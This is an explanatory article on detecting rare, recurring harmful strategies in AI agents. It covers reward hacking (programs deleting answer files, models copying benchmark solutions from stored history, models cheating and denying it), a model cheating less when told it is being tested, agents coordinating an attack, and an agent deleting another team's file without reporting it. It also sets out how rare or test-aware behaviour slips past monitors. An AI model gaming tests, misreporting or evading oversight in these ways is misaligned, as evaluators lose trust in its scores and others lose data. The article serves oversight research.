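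## Finding harmful new strategies among random errors

An agent that can run programs and delete files may do damage with a new idea before anyone has judged it. People who monitor such agents see many unwanted actions. Most are ordinary mistakes, but a few are strategies, which recur because they achieve something. These strategies are hard to recognize because a harmful strategy can pass most of the tests for a good idea.

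### High scores that nobody wanted

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of evolving programs that surprised the researchers running them. In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks and scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a high speed. Some added a somersault to travel further. To stop this, Sims had to let each creature settle before scoring began.

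In another case, researchers gave GenProg a program that sometimes sorted numbers incorrectly. GenProg repairs code by evolution, repeatedly altering a program and favoring the versions that pass the most tests. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, and GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. Comparing each output with a stored correct answer could catch this trick, but that method failed in another GenProg experiment. One program deleted the answer files, and the grader then gave perfect scores to it and the programs competing with it.

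A tall creature falls in every test and an empty list always passes, so these results are not noise. They were new to the researchers and valuable by the written standard, since Sims had asked for speed over the ground and got it. Anyone testing for value therefore has to specify whom a result should be valuable to. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rule instead of doing the intended task. It also explains much of the apparent progress of self-improving agents.

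The same output can be useless to one person and useful to another. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Some applied a force so large that the simulator could not store the number and recorded it as zero, which earned a perfect score for gentle braking. These controllers were useless to pilots, but the experiment helped start research into using evolution to find software faults.

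A random mistake usually lowers the score, whereas a successful reward hack raises it, so unusually high scores are a good place to start. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR, an evaluation organization, did this with OpenAI's o3 model. On one set of research tasks, METR staff read the runs with suspiciously high scores and found reward hacking in three families of tasks. They then read every run in those families and found far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed. A failed attempt can score as badly as a random mistake, so the score alone doesn't distinguish them.

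### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether models fail in the same way each time or in a different way. They ran a model many times on each question and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average.

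Suppose a question has four options and the first is right. We can write the right answer as (1, 0, 0, 0) and a choice of the second option as (0, 1, 0, 0). The squared error of that choice is (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)², or 2. If an agent picks the second option every time, its average answer is the same as each single answer, so the whole error is bias. If it picks each of the three wrong options equally often, every answer still has an error of 2, but the average answer is (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The bias is the squared distance from that average to the right answer, which is 1 + 3 × (⅓)², or 4/3. The remaining 2/3, a third of the total error, is variance.

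| Agent's choices over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance as share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Evenly among the three wrong options | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Right half the time, otherwise the same wrong option | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Right 99% of the time, otherwise the same wrong option | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 99.0% |
| Right 99% of the time, otherwise any wrong option | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.0199 | 99.3% |

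Hägele and colleagues call the last column "error-incoherence". Their main version of this measure replaces squared differences with the kind of divergence that Bayesian surprise uses, and they report that both versions give similar results.

They collected at least 30 samples per question. For multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, they used ten sets of worked examples and took three samples with each. They also ran each of 500 programming tasks 30 times and recorded which tests the agent's code passed. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

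Across these tests, variance made up a larger share of the error when a model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared runs on the same question. Runs of above-median length still had a substantially higher share of variance, although their accuracy was similar. A critic of the study has pointed out that this comparison leaves another explanation open. A question may have only one wrong option that a short argument can support but several that a long argument can, in which case the pattern would come from the questions rather than the models.

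The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, the share of error due to variance fell on easy general-knowledge questions, but it stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, a trend the researchers call noisy. When they trained small networks to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function, bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew. Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

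Averaging separates bias from variance in practice, as it does with judges. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32, variance fell in proportion to group size and bias stayed the same. But averaging can't correct an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

### Objections and replies

The blogger RobertM criticized the study in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026). One complaint was that the share of a model's error that comes from variance doesn't show how large the error is. If a model's variance is 0.001 and its bias is 0.000001, almost all its error is variance, but RobertM sees no reason to conclude that it won't pursue harmful goals. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, replied that this would still be a much better situation, because any unwanted goals would differ between copies of the model and over time.

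RobertM also argued that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. Sohl-Dickstein answered that incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of the three main settings. But one of those two is a survey of people's opinions about which animals, people, organizations and AI models are intelligent and coherent, and the other is the experiment with small imitation networks. The third setting, the only one that tested language models on ordinary questions, gave mixed results. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship inconsistent and describe the effect of longer reasoning as their most robust finding. Another co-author agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for AI safety.

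The most important dispute for finding harmful strategies is about agents that hide their aims. RobertM objected that the study assumes such agents don't exist. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a deceptive agent would consistently achieve a specific unwanted outcome, so its errors would count as bias. This is true if the agent acts the same way in every run. But if it uses a deliberate strategy in only 1 percent of runs, 99.0 percent of its error counts as variance, as the table shows. For an agent that makes random mistakes equally often, the share is 99.3 percent, and 30 samples could not tell the two agents apart.

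Lehman and colleagues describe a case where acting only some of the time was the strategy. Charles Ofria wanted to stop mutations from making his digital organisms reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation and removed any that outpaced its parent. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms evolved to stop reproducing when those inputs appeared. After Ofria made the inputs match those of the normal environment, the organisms evolved to perform the speed-increasing tasks at random. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then reproduce faster outside it. Splitting that organism's behavior into bias and variance would have attributed half to each.

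The method also needs a known right answer. An agent that explores without a set goal has none, and on open-ended safety questions Hägele and colleagues could measure only how much the answers varied in meaning. The method can also miss cheating when the target is flawed. On the programming tasks, the target was to pass every test, so an agent that cheated to pass them all would have zero error, with neither bias nor variance. Hägele and colleagues count reward hacking as bias, which they describe as the gap between the training objective and the one its designers intended. They believe their own tasks had no meaningful gap of this kind, but splitting error into bias and variance could not have revealed one.

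### Failures with something in common

When a failure is rare, it is more useful to ignore the successes and check whether the failures resemble one another. In the table, the rare deliberate strategy always leads to the same wrong option, while the random mistakes are spread over three wrong options. Three random failures would still all match one time in nine. An agent writing code or operating a computer can fail in far more ways, so two failures that share several unusual steps probably have the same cause.

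*ProbeAgent* (2026) groups failures by such similarities. Its system described 1,244 failures from 347 generated environments and formed 536 groups. A conventional scheme applied to 961 of the failures labeled 264 of them "incomplete", but the system had divided those 264 among 163 groups. Some groups contained failures from different models, or from the same model with different software around it, so those failures are unlikely to be isolated accidents.

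Errors can share a cause without serving a purpose. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 played 150 hands of a card game with a numerical rule for each decision. Its errors had several causes, but nearly all the errors were too cautious. In about a third of the errors that the researchers could interpret, the model worked out the right numbers, then followed a phrase such as "marginal strength" instead of the rule it had just stated. This lean toward caution is a bias in the statistical sense, but nothing suggests the model gained anything by it.

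### Comparing one group of runs with another

Reading thousands of failures is slow, and an AI judge may miss a trick that nobody has described to it. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from a programming benchmark where some agents copied the official solution from a project's stored history. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of these actions, it described the action as routine. It recognized the problem only after reading a report that explained it.

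Their tool, also called Hodoscope, looks for actions that are common in one group of runs and rare in others. The groups might be different models on the same tasks, or one model on different tasks. It works in five steps:

1. It splits every run into single actions, such as running a command.
2. A language model summarizes what each action did and why, leaving out details of the particular task.
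3. The tool computes an embedding of each summary and places it on a two-dimensional map where similar actions lie close together.
4. The tool estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map, then subtracts the average density of the other groups.
5. A person looks at actions from the places where one group stands out, and decides whether anything is wrong.

For example, suppose 8 percent of one model's actions fall in a small region, compared with 0, 1 and 2 percent for three other models. The difference is 8 − 1, or 7 percentage points, so the region stands out. If all four models had 8 percent there, the difference would be zero.

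The tool can also suggest an order for reading. It multiplies the weight it gives to an action's difference in density by the action's distance from the nearest action already chosen. That distance is the novelty score with k = 1 and the chosen actions as the reference set.

Zhong and colleagues used Hodoscope to find an unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark where agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project. The original code was still in the project's history. On the map, actions that searched this history formed a cluster that was especially dense for one model, MiniMax-M2.5. The benchmark's maintainers removed the history and tested the models again:

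| Model | Score before repair | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

All these scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test had only 16 tasks. If so, four of the models lost two tasks each, and ordinary variation between runs could produce a drop that small. The table also lists only the models the researchers considered affected. The evidence for MiniMax-M2.5 is much stronger because it lost five tasks, the researchers had seen it copying, and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds once it could no longer copy.

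To measure how much reading the tool saves, Zhong and colleagues counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first clear case of cheating. They did this for Commit0 and for two benchmarks with known problems. In ImpossibleBench, the tasks have no honest solution, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The third test used runs of the model iQuest on SWE-bench, where the stored history again contained the answers. These are averages over ten random halves of the data:

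| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Actions least like other groups' clusters | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Distance from actions already read | 11 | 149 | 40 |

Hodoscope reached the first case 6 to 23 times sooner than reading actions at random. Choosing actions only by their distance from those already read was slower on average than random reading in all three tests. A search for the most unusual actions finds many harmless oddities, because random errors scatter across the map. A strategy an agent uses repeatedly forms a dense patch, and comparing densities favors such patches.

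The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers measured it within a group they knew contained cheating, and they used an automatic rule to identify each case. A real reviewer wouldn't know which group to start with and might not recognize an unfamiliar trick. Still, the researchers report that each of their three investigations took less than ten minutes of reading and no more than 12 actions.

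Descriptions found this way can also help some AI judges. When Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench to the judges' instructions, two older models became better at detecting it, but GPT-5.4-mini became worse. With false alarms allowed on 5 percent of honest runs, the share of cheating runs it caught fell from 86 to 58 percent. The researchers suggest that the examples led it to look for those particular tricks and overlook others.

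### Behavior that comparison misses

Comparing groups loses its advantage when every group behaves badly in the same way, which can happen even with models from different companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. If they used the same trick equally often, a map comparing only those five would show no difference. The trick might show up if an older model were added, or if the same model were compared on tasks where cheating helps and tasks where it doesn't, which is how Zhong and colleagues used ImpossibleBench.

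Very rare actions are also hard to see, because one or two points don't form a patch. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) presents a collection of 169 research runs that contain reward hacking. The typical run has 264 commands, of which only one is a hack. The researchers inserted the hacks into 128 of the runs, so the collection may not show how rare hacking commands are in practice.

A distinctive action isn't necessarily bad, either. A model may stand out only because it prefers another way of finding bugs. Zhong and colleagues leave a person to decide whether the action is bad, so the result depends on whether that person can tell what the action was for. A strategy too complex for the reviewer to follow may look like noise, as AlphaZero's moves do to an average Go player.

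### How many runs it takes

If an agent uses a strategy in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| How often the agent uses the strategy | 5 runs | 30 runs | 300 runs | 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 10 | 41% | 96% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 run in 100 | 5% | 26% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 0.5% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
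| 1 run in 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

*The Hot Mess of AI* usually uses 30 samples per question. That many samples would have about a three in four chance of missing a strategy used in 1 percent of runs. Seeing the strategy once doesn't show that it recurs. The chance of seeing it at least twice is under 4 percent in 30 runs, about 80 percent in 300, and 95 percent in about 470.

The same formula gives the highest rate at which an agent could plausibly use a strategy that never appeared in testing. If an agent used a strategy in 9.5 percent of its runs, about one in 20 sets of 30 runs would not include it. An evaluator who doesn't see the strategy in 30 runs can therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above 9.5 percent. After 300 runs without it, the limit is about 1 percent.

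Some tests use far fewer repeats. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a tracker by the safety company Gray Swan that measures reward hacking in 25 scenarios and runs each variant five times. The rates ranged from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Averaging over many scenarios can show a difference that large, but five runs of one variant would miss a strategy that appears in 1 percent of runs 95 percent of the time.

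Rare behavior matters because people use these systems so often. An agent that does something harmful in one run in 10,000 will do it about 100 times in a million runs. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), some requests produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more samples. The paper proposes a way to estimate the probability of such answers with 5 percent of the samples that simple repetition would need.

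In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate instead. They estimate the probability that each test request produces a given behavior. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of requests grows, so they can forecast the risk for up to a thousand times as many requests as they tested. Both methods require someone to define the behavior beforehand, so they can estimate how common a known strategy is but can't discover a new one.

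The formula also assumes that every run has the same chance of showing the strategy. An overall rate of 1 percent might instead mean that one request in 100 triggers the strategy every time. Repeating any single request 300 times would then show it either always or never, so an evaluator would learn more from trying 300 different requests. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) found that its estimates for one rare behavior, extreme consumption of computing resources, varied substantially with the mix of requests.

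Agents that communicate can't be treated as independent. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages about getting past a test, so the 700 attackers do not count as 700 separate discoveries.

Like Ofria's organisms, an agent may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt opened by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 percent. At these rates, five runs would catch Fable 5.2 cheating at least once 87 percent of the time without the extra line and 30 percent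 of the time with it. peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single environment. If it holds more widely, a low cheating rate in an obvious test is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

### Judging a single incident

When an agent does something harmful once, investigators can test whether it was a strategy by rerunning the agent from the moment before the action. If it normally takes such an action in 1 percent of runs but does so in 12 of 20 reruns, chance is not a plausible explanation, and something in the situation must be prompting it. They could then remove the benefit, for instance by fixing the scoring flaw that the action exploited. If the agent stops, it was probably acting for the benefit, but if it continues, a misread instruction or a faulty tool becomes more likely.

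If the action never recurs, the investigators learn much less. Twenty restarts without the action are compatible with a rate of up to about 14 percent. The investigators may also have failed to recreate the situation, or the agent may have recognized the restart as a test.

The record of a single run can sometimes show whether a behavior was a harmful strategy or a random error, without repeating the run. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, counts an attempt to exploit the scoring only if the agent's commands are enough to show that purpose, and it includes attempts that the agent later reversed. The agent's stated reasoning can support such a finding but is never required, because the amount of reasoning shown varies greatly between models.

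*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) gives an example of such evidence. An agent requested the exact text of its task's tests from a public website, and the expected answers in that text then appeared in its work. Together, the request and the copied answers show that the agent looked for the tests and used them. The paper treats other cases as unearned passes, in which an agent gets credit without meeting the requirements but nothing in the record shows that it exploited the grader on purpose. This can happen when a flaw in the grader gives credit to an honest mistake.

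An incident can do harm even when reviewers find no strategy behind it. In one of Gray Swan's tests, according to Faisal, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The agent might have chosen the file because deleting it was the quickest way to meet the target, or it might have misjudged whether anyone needed it. The other team loses the file either way, but the agent's reason matters for predicting what it will do next, since a strategy that works is likely to return wherever the same opportunity exists. Backups and limits on what an agent can delete protect against both, and nobody needs to know the agent's reason before putting them in place.
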